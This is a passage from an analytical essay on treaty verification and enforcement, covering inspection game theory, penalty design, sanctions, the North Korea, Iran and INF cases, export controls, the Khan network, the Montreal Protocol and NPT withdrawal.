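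An inspector can do better by publicly binding itself to a rate of inspection. Suppose it commits to visiting 26 per cent of the time. If a party gains 10 from cheating undetected and loses 30 if caught, it expects to lose 0.4 by cheating, so it complies. Violations fall to zero, and the inspector's expected cost falls from 1 to 0.26. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. The inspector should publish the rate but keep the dates secret, for the same reasons that favour unannounced visits.

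The commitment has to be binding because each visit looks unnecessary once every party complies. A treaty can help by fixing the inspectors' budget for several years, or by requiring visits as well as permitting them. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, allowed for imperfect instruments that raise false alarms and found that, under reasonable assumptions, a party that knows the procedures in advance will still behave legally.

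A fixed number of inspections can undo much of this benefit, because the other side can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has a limited number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods, and who can detect a violation only in the period when it happens. With three visits in twelve months, the chance of inspection averages 25 per cent a month, which seems to satisfy the deterrence condition if the gain is again 10 and the loss 30.

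But suppose the inspector picks three months at random in advance. The party can wait for the third visit and then cheat without risk, unless that visit falls in December. It gets this opportunity three years in four, so its expected gain is 7.5. The inspector's best plan is to hold visits back, starting with only a 17.5 per cent chance of a visit in January. This lowers the party's expected gain to about 3, but still does not deter a party patient enough to wait until the visits run out.

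With an independent 25 per cent chance of an inspection each month, the expected gain from cheating would fall to zero. Inspections would still average three a year, but about one year in six would need five or more. Under an annual quota, a cheater can tell when the year's inspections have been used up, so negotiators who argue over the size of the quota, as the Americans and Soviets did in the test-ban talks, may be arguing over the wrong quantity.

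### Why penalties may be kept moderate

If heavier penalties deter more, it seems natural to make them as heavy as possible. One reason not to is that monitors make mistakes. Let $f$ be the chance that they accuse a party which has kept the rules, and suppose it then suffers the full loss $L$. Complying now has an expected cost of $fL$, and the smallest loss that deters cheating is

$$L = \frac{G(1-p)}{p-f}.$$

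The seismic calculation for a 300-kiloton test under the 150-kiloton limit gave a detection probability of $p = 0.62$ and a false-alarm rate of $f = 0.05$. If the illegal test is worth 10, a loss of 6.7 is enough to deter it. Raising the loss to 30 does not deter this violation any further, but it increases the expected undeserved punishment for twenty legal tests at the limit from 6.7 to 30. If better instruments raise detection to 96 per cent with the same rate of false alarms, the necessary loss falls to about 0.4. Poor monitoring therefore requires heavier penalties, even though that is when penalties hurt the largest number of innocent parties.

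Downs and Rocke's *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995) adds a reason for moderate penalties that applies even when everyone can see who broke the rules. They were trying to explain why governments had given world trade agreements such weak enforcement. A government that signs a trade agreement doesn't know which of its industries will later demand protection, or how badly it will need their support. If every breach brought ruinous punishment, some governments would refuse to sign, and others would abandon the agreement at the first domestic crisis. A moderate penalty lets a government break a rule under extreme pressure, accept the penalty, and remain in the agreement.

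Suppose a trade agreement bars a government from protecting an industry. Protection is worth 5 to the government in an ordinary year and 50 in one bad year out of twenty, and each breach costs its trading partners 20. If the government always has to pay its partners 20 for a breach, it will comply in ordinary years. In the bad year it will break the rule and gain 30 after paying the penalty, and its partners will be no worse off. A penalty of 60 would prevent that breach too, but it might drive the government out of the agreement.

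This doesn't contradict the claim by Downs and colleagues that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. A penalty can be heavy enough to protect the basic bargain and still too light to stop every breach. But the argument for moderate penalties comes from trade, where a government can remove a tariff it imposed and other governments can compensate for it, whereas nobody can compensate for an epidemic. When one violator can cause the whole harm with a technology, moderate penalties make sense for late declarations and technical overruns, but hardly at all for breaches of the central prohibition.

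Arms control offers at least one example of tolerance on a larger scale. START barred Russia from adding warheads to existing types of missile and required new types to differ substantially from old ones. But in 2007 Russia tested the Topol-M, a single-warhead missile, with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, write that this would normally have counted as a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds more warheads than it otherwise could have. The United States chose not to object. The two sides' joint commission agreed that the new missile's container would carry a red-painted box so that inspectors could tell the two missiles apart.

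The red box kept inspections working and avoided a quarrel over a treaty that was due to expire in 2009. It also set an uncomfortable precedent by showing that the two governments could agree to ignore the substance of a rule when neither wanted a dispute.

### Does tolerance invite more violations?

Paula DeSutter, a former US assistant secretary of state for verification, argued against tolerating violations at a House Armed Services Committee hearing, *INF Withdrawal and the Future of Arms Control* (2019). She compared treaty limits to lines in the sand. If a country repeatedly crosses one line and nothing happens, she argued, every other line becomes weaker, because the violator and everyone watching may conclude that cheating has no consequences.

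Some statistical evidence supports her view. Kaplow (2014) proposed that governments judge an institution by its record, so past violations should make future ones more likely wherever members restrain themselves in return for restraint by others. He tested this on violations of the nuclear non-proliferation regime and reported strong support. The correlation is hard to interpret, since a worsening security climate could cause both the earlier and the later violations. Still, the mechanism is plausible. If it operates, tolerating a breach does more harm than the simple deterrence condition implies, because it also makes other members more likely to violate the rules.

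Publicizing violations can be useful, but it can also do harm if learning of them leads other governments to commit their own. *Spotlight's Harsh Glare* examines when the United States, the strongest advocate of the non-proliferation regime, publicized breaches and when it kept them quiet. Silence might keep other governments from learning that the rules are weak, but it also removes public pressure on the violator, as the record of radioactive leaks from Soviet underground tests suggests.

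DeSutter doesn't want every breach punished. She says governments often break agreements by mistake, and proposes to tell mistakes from deliberate violations by how the government responds to a complaint. In earlier disputes under the INF Treaty, Moscow never admitted a violation or apologized, but it often returned to compliance. She argues that a government that refuses to correct a breach probably committed it on purpose.

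This is a sensible test, although a government that monitors have wrongly accused can fail it because the government has nothing to correct. The test also suggests an answer to the objection. Tolerance is least likely to invite more cheating when the parties write down in advance what they will tolerate and still question every breach, as in the understanding about one or two slight breaches of the 150-kiloton limit. When a government decides privately and case by case, others must guess the real limit.

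### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the negotiators of his day worried too much about detection. In a RAND Corporation memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960), he wrote that a potential violator would fear detection only if it expected the consequences to outweigh its gains. He turned the argument into a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", where he argued that a government would cheat despite excellent inspection if it believed it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

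Iklé found most of the possible reactions to a violation weak, as Roberts (2001) explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*. International outrage fades quickly. Economic and political sanctions might frighten a cautious violator but not an adventurous one, and the injured country might give them up to protect other policies it considered more important. Military responses could be restorative or punitive. A cheater who expects a restorative response sees the gamble as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because that response only brings back the situation that would have existed without the treaty.

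A restorative response sets $L$ at zero in the deterrence condition. The violator gains if it goes undetected and is no worse off if it is caught, so only the certainty of detection could deter it. Iklé therefore wanted punitive responses that would leave the violator worse off than if it had never cheated. Such responses would require what he called a double sacrifice, since the injured country would have to spend more on defence and accept the risk of a faster arms race. He doubted that democracies would make that sacrifice.

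Forty years later Roberts found that governments had built many more tools for dealing with violations, including consultative commissions and specialized agencies, and that the UN Security Council had become a court of last resort. But treaties had also spread from the two superpowers to the whole world, and while a Soviet violation had threatened the United States directly, a violation of a global treaty may threaten only the violator's neighbours. Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little in Iraq's. Roberts also observed that many American allies had come to distrust US evidence, partly because the Reagan administration had failed to prove its claims about Soviet chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia. He suspected, however, that some allies found it easier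 to dispute the evidence than to act on it.

### South Korea and Taiwan

American pressure worked best on countries that depended on the United States. South Korea had arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France, but cancelled the purchase in January 1976 after the United States threatened to withhold finance for a power reactor and reconsider the wider alliance. Taiwan promised that year to give up reprocessing, but later resumed secret work. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at the institute responsible, defected to the United States with evidence of the work, and the United States made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor.

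In both cases the United States found out before the programme had produced a bomb, and was able and willing to impose an enormous loss by itself. Taiwan's second attempt suggests that the response to its first had stopped the work without removing the motive. Only a well-placed informant revealed the second attempt, and a treaty could not have provided for one.

It is puzzling that either government started a programme if the threat was so strong. Miller suggests in his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, that a threat of sanctions can stop a programme already under way when the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions. Governments could easily make that mistake in the early 1970s, before Congress had passed most of the laws that made such penalties automatic, but they had less reason to make it later.

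### The hidden record of sanctions

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that sanctions look ineffective because people judge them by the governments they failed to deter. Since the late 1970s, when American law made the threat credible, leaders considering a nuclear weapons programme have been able to estimate the harm from sanctions in advance. Those who depend on American trade and protection avoid such programmes. Those who go ahead mostly lead regimes with little American trade or protection to lose, so the sanctions imposed on them usually fail.

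The record of imposed sanctions can understate how well a sanctions policy works, because it omits the governments that the threat deterred. Suppose that twenty governments want nuclear weapons, and that the threat of sanctions deters the sixteen that depend on the United States. The other four start programmes, and sanctions stop none of them. Counting only imposed sanctions gives a success rate of zero, although the policy prevented sixteen of the twenty programmes.

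Nicholas Miller of Brown University tested the argument with a global statistical analysis covering 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American non-proliferation sanctions, and studies of South Korea and Taiwan. After the late 1970s, countries that depended on the United States became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Sanctions rarely stopped a programme that was already running. The timing also fits the broader history, since according to Miller nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have since.

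The selection argument could easily become impossible to refute, since a failed sanction and an absent programme both seem to support it. Miller's comparison partly avoids this problem, because dependence on the United States should have mattered less before the threat of sanctions became credible. Other explanations are harder to rule out. Countries that depend on the United States often have an American security guarantee, which reduces their need for a bomb and also gives them more to lose by seeking one. Many countries also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the same period, in the 1970s. Reviewers of Miller's later book, in ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9*, nevertheless found his case for sanctions convincing. The evidence does seem good enough to reject the view that the failure against North Korea shows sanctions don't work, but it is weaker on how many bombs sanctions prevented.

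Civil nuclear power may strengthen the same effect. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that a country with a civil programme is more likely to be detected if it seeks weapons, and has more to lose from sanctions. These effects raise $p$ and $L$ respectively in the deterrence condition. A civil programme also provides relevant skills and equipment, so it can increase a country's ability to build a bomb while reducing its incentive to try.

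### North Korea

North Korea is the clearest case of detection without an effective response. In 1992, inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium on more occasions than it had declared. It conducted its first nuclear test in 2006, so other governments had fourteen years to act, far longer than any response window the IAEA plans for.

Sanctions did achieve a delay. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme for eight years in return for energy and better relations. Roberts reports that the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, thought sanctions had been instrumental in that decision. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Washington think-tank CNAS, Miller blames both sides for the freeze's collapse. North Korea started a secret enrichment programme, but only after the United States had repeatedly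 delayed the promised benefits, including relief from sanctions.

Better monitoring of North Korea in 1992 would have changed very little, because no available punishment was both heavy enough and acceptable to the governments that would have had to impose it. North Korea traded little with the United States. China could have hurt it badly but feared the consequences of a North Korean collapse, and a military strike might have started a war within artillery range of Seoul. North Korea could absorb some reactions and discourage others, much as Iklé had predicted. After 2006 the Security Council imposed heavy sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons, which made any military response more dangerous.

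### Iran

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran and six major powers agreed to in 2015, was an attempt to design the response to a violation in advance. Its negotiators aimed for a breakout time of one year. Breakout is a move, open or secret, from permitted activity to the forbidden capability, and breakout time here meant the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the agreement, American officials estimated this time at two or three months. To lengthen it, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and kept no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium.

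A year was long enough for a slow response. Any one party could complain that Iran was violating the agreement and, if the complaint went unresolved, bring back the earlier UN sanctions within about two months. This left roughly ten months for detection and any further measures. The procedure also addressed Iklé's worry about political will, because governments did not have to agree to punish a violator, as they usually do. Sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a friend of Iran could not block them with a veto.

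The agreement protected better against Iranian cheating than against an American exit. In 2018 the United States withdrew and restored its own sanctions, although the evidence showed that Iran was complying. Miller argues in a CNAS commentary that this damaged deterrence generally, because a threat works only if the target can avoid punishment by behaving well. He also cites Libya, whose leader gave up his weapons programmes in 2003 and lost power in 2011 to rebels backed by NATO air power, and Iraq, which remained under sanctions after dismantling its programmes.

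His point fits easily into the deterrence condition. If a government expects to suffer a loss $S$ even when it complies, cheating fails to pay only when

$$p \ge \frac{G+S}{G+L}.$$

Suppose a government gains 10 from an undetected violation and loses 30 from a detected one. If it would also lose 10 despite complying, the detection probability needed to deter it rises from 25 to 50 per cent. If it would lose 30 despite complying, only certain detection is enough. Miller recommends faster and more reliable sanctions relief, and involving Congress earlier so that a later government is less likely to break the bargain. He also wants policymakers to put non-proliferation ahead of other disputes with a country. That would be difficult in practice, because the disputes that make a government worth deterring also make voters reluctant to see it rewarded.

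Iran began to exceed the limits openly in 2019 and started enriching uranium to 60 per cent in 2021. By mid-June 2025 the IAEA estimated that it had about 440 kg at that level, which contained more than ten significant quantities. The one-year margin had disappeared long before. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. In August, Britain, France and Germany began the procedure for restoring UN sanctions. The sanctions returned on 28 September, though Russia and China objected that the move had no legal force.

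The strikes destroyed equipment but also cut off information. In November 2025 the IAEA reported that it had been unable to verify the enriched stock since the attacks. A government that has lost its declared plants has more reason to use a secret one, and inspectors who have lost access are less likely to find it. *The Right Tool* (2021) argues that governments choosing among ways to stop a nuclear programme should weigh the dangerous reactions each may provoke as well as its chance of success. Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the usual cautionary example, because some historians believe it pushed Iraq from a slow, hesitant effort into the secret programme that inspectors later missed. Military force can delay a programme, but without renewed monitoring, other governments may not know for how long.

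### The end of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty lasted through many Soviet violations but ended after a dispute over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. It allowed a government to test a sea-launched or air-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land, as long as it didn't later test or deploy the same missile on a mobile ground launcher. According to Podvig and Woolf, the United States believed that Russia had tested the 9M729 to a forbidden range from a fixed launcher and then put it on mobile launchers. Russia apparently replied that the long-range tests had used a different missile. The inspections that might have helped settle the dispute had ended in 2001.

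The United States and Russia never agreed on the facts. The United States raised the alleged violation privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014, but the treaty's commission didn't meet to discuss it until late 2016. The United States named the missile only in late 2017 and described the alleged violation a year later. It shared its evidence with some NATO allies, which accepted its conclusion, but not with Russia or the public. Russia made accusations of its own, including that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire cruise missiles. In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach, and in February 2019 it gave six months' notice of withdrawal. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

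The witnesses at the 2019 hearing disagreed about whether the US withdrawal from the treaty punished Russia. DeSutter argued that years of diplomacy had failed and that the United States could not go on observing a treaty alone, though she thought withdrawal was not a sufficient response by itself. Richard Lugar, who had managed the treaty's passage through the Senate, said that it was easier to expose, counter and reverse Russian violations inside the treaty than outside it. Alexander Vershbow, a former deputy head of NATO, considered withdrawal legally justified but politically questionable. He said that President Putin had long wanted to escape the treaty, partly because China and Pakistan were free to build such missiles, and that withdrawal might have given him what he wanted.

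If Vershbow was right about Putin's wishes, withdrawal was an even weaker deterrent than Iklé's restorative response. Withdrawal punishes a violator only if the violator still wants the treaty. A government that no longer wants it would cheat in secret for as long as it could and lose nothing when the others left.

Moscow had also denied for years that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation, but Washington had more leverage in that case. American officials reportedly warned that the Senate was unlikely to accept START, which Mikhail Gorbachev wanted, while the radar remained. The United States also made its case openly, and Soviet officials let three members of Congress visit the site in 1987. Washington could threaten to withhold a future agreement that Moscow valued without giving up the existing one. By 2014, relations had deteriorated so far that it had no comparable agreement to withhold.

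Even if withdrawal didn't deter Russia, it freed the United States to build its own missiles, which Vershbow thought might be more useful against China than in Europe. To counter Russia's new missile, he preferred adapting existing American programmes and strengthening missile defences, which would deny Russia much of the military advantage. He also suggested that both sides renounce nuclear-armed versions and allow inspections to confirm it.

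## States that stay outside or leave

A state that never signs a treaty can build the banned weapon without violating the treaty. It admits no inspectors and has no membership to lose, so most of the monitoring and penalties that restrain members don't apply to it. Members can still make the weapon harder to obtain or joining more attractive, but how well either works depends on why the state stayed out.

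Some governments stay out because they want the weapon. Others object to the cost or to unequal terms. A government with no plan to cheat may also refuse to join because it fears what inspectors would learn.

### The risk of letting inspectors in

Two rivals could in principle agree to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons and save the money. A government can open its territory to inspectors until cheating becomes visible, so fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the obstacle is the other information inspectors gain. Inspectors who check a base for banned missiles, for example, also learn how to attack it.

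In their model, one state might arm, and another watches it and can respond by arming or attacking. Monitoring has to be good enough to make compliance worthwhile. Let $\lambda$ be the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one period, $\tau$ the chance that monitors detect an unsuccessful attempt, $k$ the cost of trying, and $B$ the gain from having the weapon instead of being caught and punished. Let $S$ be the most that the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the discount for later payoffs, compliance pays when

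$$[\lambda + (1-\lambda)\tau]\,S \ \ge\ \lambda B - k.$$

The left side is the reward a cheater expects to lose, since the deal ends if the attempt succeeds or is detected. Suppose the reward is worth 20, the weapon is worth 60 and an attempt costs 1. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, monitors need a detection probability of about 17 per cent to deter it. If better engineers raise the chance of success to 20 per cent, the required detection probability rises to about 44 per cent.

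Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. There is also a security requirement, which limits how open the arming state can safely be. If access good enough for a 44 per cent chance of detection would also let the watching state win a war with few losses, that state might prefer to attack, so the arming state will refuse access. No deal is possible when deterring cheating requires more openness than is safe. The model also implies that without this conflict some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. That conclusion seems too strong for work that fits in one small laboratory, because it assumes that enough access would reveal any violation.

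Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq, which they argue obstructed the most intrusive inspections to protect Saddam Hussein, when it had nothing left to hide. After the Gulf War, the United States wanted inspectors to enter his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, while it was also backing attempts to overthrow him. The office that had concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also handled his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of guilt. Coe and Vaynman's explanation fits the years after 1996, when Iraq had suspended its programmes, better than 1991, when it was still hiding enrichment equipment. Even after the suspension, Iraq planned to resume the work once sanctions ended.

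Britain resisted inspection between the world wars partly because some of its military stocks were so low that the Admiralty considered them acceptable only while other countries didn't know. The great powers still agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count because shipyards took years to build them in the open. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, since factories could switch quickly from airliners to bombers.

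Negotiators can sometimes reduce the conflict by changing how inspections work. In the INF talks, the United States first demanded nearly unlimited inspection, then proposed intrusive access to only one production facility. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing how other missiles worked. A neutral monitor can also help if both sides trust it to report violations and keep everything else secret. Better satellites reduce the need for visits.

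The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases therefore matter, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that spending safer inspections would have prevented.

### Missile silos and biotechnology

The conflict between openness and security is worse for some technologies than for others. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe attribute the difference to two properties. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and civilian industry use it. Inspectors need to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and doing so exposes more secrets when integration is high.

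| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: little need for intrusive checks and little risk from them | Warships and aircraft: governments rely on intelligence or restrict what inspectors see |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: governments need close inspection but can usually tolerate it | Biotechnology, drones and modern satellites: close inspection is necessary but reveals too much |

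Long-range missiles moved into the easiest group over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on them, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles sat in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites with extensive support buildings. The United States could now count the silos by satellite, and the first SALT agreement needed no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe emphasize that missiles and space rockets had become easier to tell apart. Both changes probably helped.

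A vaccine plant and a biological weapons plant can use the same fermenters, and a satellite photograph won't show what is growing inside. Inspectors would have to take samples and read production records. Armed forces have few uses for biological agents, but biotechnology is widely used in medicine and agriculture, so such inspections could expose valuable trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans these weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001, partly to protect commercial and defence secrets.

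Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapon technologies and found almost no agreements in the bottom-right group. They count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory because nobody can verify it properly. This reading is somewhat generous, since the theory predicted that governments would struggle to agree at all. The classification also involves judgement, and some technologies have moved between groups. Military satellites were few and easy to identify in the 1960s, but by the 1980s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be as hard to control as satellites, and suggest that governments limit observable behaviour instead.

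### Controls on suppliers

If a state won't join, members can refuse to sell it what it needs. India's nuclear test in May 1974 used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. They keep common lists of sensitive goods. Since 1992, their rules have generally barred nuclear sales to any state that isn't a recognized nuclear-weapon state unless it accepts inspection of all its nuclear facilities.

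Seven governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987, and it now has 35 members. They refuse almost all sales of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km, which is roughly what a simple nuclear warhead would require. They consider sales of less sensitive items case by case. The regime is not a treaty. Each government issues its own export licences, and the other members can do little except complain if it approves a bad sale.

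Suppliers' refusals to sell mostly raise the buyer's costs and slow it down, which is also the aim of export controls on AI chips. Suppose a centrifuge programme needs five specialized parts, each made by ten firms, and every firm has a 90 per cent chance of turning the buyer away. The chance of finding a seller for any one part is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65 per cent, and the chance of finding all five parts is $0.65^5$, or about 12 per cent. But the buyer can try again next year or learn to make the missing parts, so the controls are more likely to delay the programme than to end it.

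Sellers outside an export control arrangement can undo much of its effect. North Korea sold missiles to Iran, Pakistan and Syria, among others. Members also make exceptions for countries they want as partners. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that buyers must accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities, mainly because the United States pressed for it. India placed more of its civilian reactors under inspection in return, but other holdouts could reasonably conclude that they might one day get nuclear trade without giving up nuclear weapons.

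### The Khan network and Libya

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which bought many of the parts from European firms, often as components that the export lists didn't yet cover. Khan and his foreign suppliers later used the same contacts to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

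The network was dangerous because it offered a nearly complete package. In the five-part example, a buyer who finds such a seller no longer needs to succeed five times. Libya ordered about 10,000 centrifuges and received uranium and a bomb design. Workshops in several countries made the parts, and traders moved them through Dubai, so an exporter who saw one component had little reason to suspect a weapons programme.

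American and British intelligence had penetrated the network by 2003. In October they arranged for a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to divert to an Italian port, where officials removed thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya had already begun secret talks about its weapons programmes in March, and it publicly renounced the programmes in December. Bush administration officials credited the invasion of Iraq. Others point to years of sanctions and to negotiations that had started in 1999. The seizure came too late to have prompted the talks, but it probably made it much harder for Libya to keep the enrichment programme out of them.

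After about six years of dealing with the network, Libya had assembled only small groups of test centrifuges and, by its own account, had never enriched any uranium with them. It could buy centrifuge parts faster than it could train engineers to run the machines.

Pakistan was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but Libya was a member, so the case shows that a holdout can help members cheat. Members might accept a holdout's weapons and still press it hard to control its exports. In April 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to control sensitive exports and to outlaw the supply of such weapons to non-state groups. The resolution applied to Pakistan even though it had not signed the treaty.

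The response could not recover everything Khan had sold. Pakistan's president pardoned him after a televised confession, and Pakistan did not let foreign investigators question him. Investigators later found electronic plans for a compact warhead on computers belonging to Swiss members of the network, and nobody knows how many copies exist.

### How the Montreal Protocol made joining pay

The governments that negotiated the Montreal Protocol worried that production would move to countries outside it. If members made 90 of every 100 tonnes of a harmful chemical and stopped completely, but outsiders increased their output from 10 tonnes to 40 in response, world production would fall by 60 per cent instead of 90.

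The Montreal Protocol required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990, and an amendment required them to stop exporting them to non-members starting in 1993. Members also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that hadn't joined could avoid the restrictions by showing that it followed the protocol's rules.

Barrett's account of why this worked depends on how many countries have already joined. When there are few members, staying out costs little, and a country that joins gives up trade with many outsiders. When nearly everyone has joined, the outsider is the one that loses its markets. Suppose that 100 countries trade equally, that trade in the affected goods with each partner is worth 1, and that giving up CFCs costs $c$. If $m$ of the other 99 countries are members, an outsider loses $m$, while a country that joins loses $c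 + (99 - m)$. Joining pays when

$$m > \frac{99 + c}{2}.$$

If $c$ is 30, the tipping point is 65 members. Above it, each remaining outsider does better by joining and no member wants to leave, so participation is self-enforcing. Members may not have to carry out the threat for long, because few outsiders remain.

A threat to cut off trade is credible only if members would rather carry it out than back down. Barrett argued that the Montreal Protocol's threat was credible because, without trade restrictions, production could have moved abroad, so members would have lost business to outsiders and protected less of the ozone layer. The protocol also took effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it, so the first members did not have to start alone.

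Developing countries used few of these chemicals in the 1980s but expected to need more for cheap refrigeration. The protocol gave them an extra ten years to comply. In 1990 richer members also agreed to create a fund that would pay the additional cost of switching to substitutes. In the example above, a payment of 20 lowers the tipping point from 65 members to 55. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for financial help, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

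The trade restrictions were only part of the reason countries joined. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and rich countries expected large health benefits from protecting the ozone layer, so $c$ was modest for many of them. If $c$ were above 99 in the example, a country would stay out even if all the others joined. Membership also doesn't guarantee compliance, since the illegal CFC-11 came from inside the regime.

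### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain

A government that thinks its survival depends on a nuclear weapon has a very high $c$, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers it comparatively little. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they keep access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognized nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The largest benefit is probably that a member's neighbours also promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*.

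India, Israel and Pakistan have never accepted this bargain. The treaty recognizes as nuclear powers only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so India would have to disarm to join. India considers this distinction discriminatory, and its rival China has nuclear weapons. Pakistan built its bomb largely in response to India's. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but it has fought several wars with its neighbours and is unlikely to give up any it has in exchange for better access to reactor technology.

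Holdouts sometimes join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991. France and China, which the treaty allowed to keep their weapons, followed in 1992. Argentina and Brazil had stayed out for decades, but after both returned to civilian rule, they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites. Argentina then joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Their case fits the argument of Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, as New Books Network summarizes it, that political change at home can make an agreement between rivals possible.

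Dissatisfaction among the treaty's members may endanger it more than the three holdouts do. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row, this time largely because of a sentence about Iran. The conference's president called the outcome "disastrous for this regime". Many states without nuclear weapons also complained that the nuclear powers had avoided specific commitments to disarm. Still, members expressed general support for the treaty, and they had kept it going after the previous two failures.

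### Leaving the treaty legally

A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council (Zee News, *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*). No court reviews the decision. North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal.

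The withdrawal clause leaves open a legal route to breakout, because a government can build enrichment plants under inspection, collect enriched uranium, and then leave. The three-month notice period is longer than the few weeks the IAEA estimates a state would need to turn separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium into bomb parts, but far shorter than the one-year margin in the 2015 agreement with Iran. Other governments would have to organize a response quickly, and the withdrawing state could keep its plants while they argued.

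But a treaty without an exit might have had fewer members, and notice of withdrawal gives a warning that a secret cheater would not. Governments can reduce what a state gains by leaving. The Security Council affirmed in 2009 that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before it withdrew. Suppliers can write contracts that require a buyer that withdraws to keep accepting inspections of the equipment or to return it.

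After the strikes of June 2025, Iran let inspectors visit some undamaged sites but not the bombed ones. The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against and can veto any action by the Council.

In Iran, 130 lawmakers have called for withdrawal from the NPT, claiming that supervision had become "a tool for identifying and targeting the country's power components" (Tehran Times, *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*). Coe and Vaynman describe this fear. The lawmakers have an obvious interest in blaming inspectors, and foreign governments knew of Iran's main enrichment plants before inspectors first entered them. But if Iran sincerely believes that inspections help attackers, it would be less willing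 to readmit inspectors, whether or not the belief is true.

In November, Iran's Assembly of Experts, a senior clerical body, called for a discussion of withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The foreign ministry replied that nobody had communicated a decision to withdraw and that Iran still considered itself bound by the treaty, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

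### When one holdout is too many

A small holdout from the Montreal Protocol would have done only limited damage, but a single nuclear holdout could cause a catastrophe, so the success of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has depended partly on the restraint of states outside it. India, Israel and Pakistan have had nuclear weapons for decades without using them, which is reassuring about those three governments. But a regime's members can't choose which states stay outside, and other holdouts might be less restrained.

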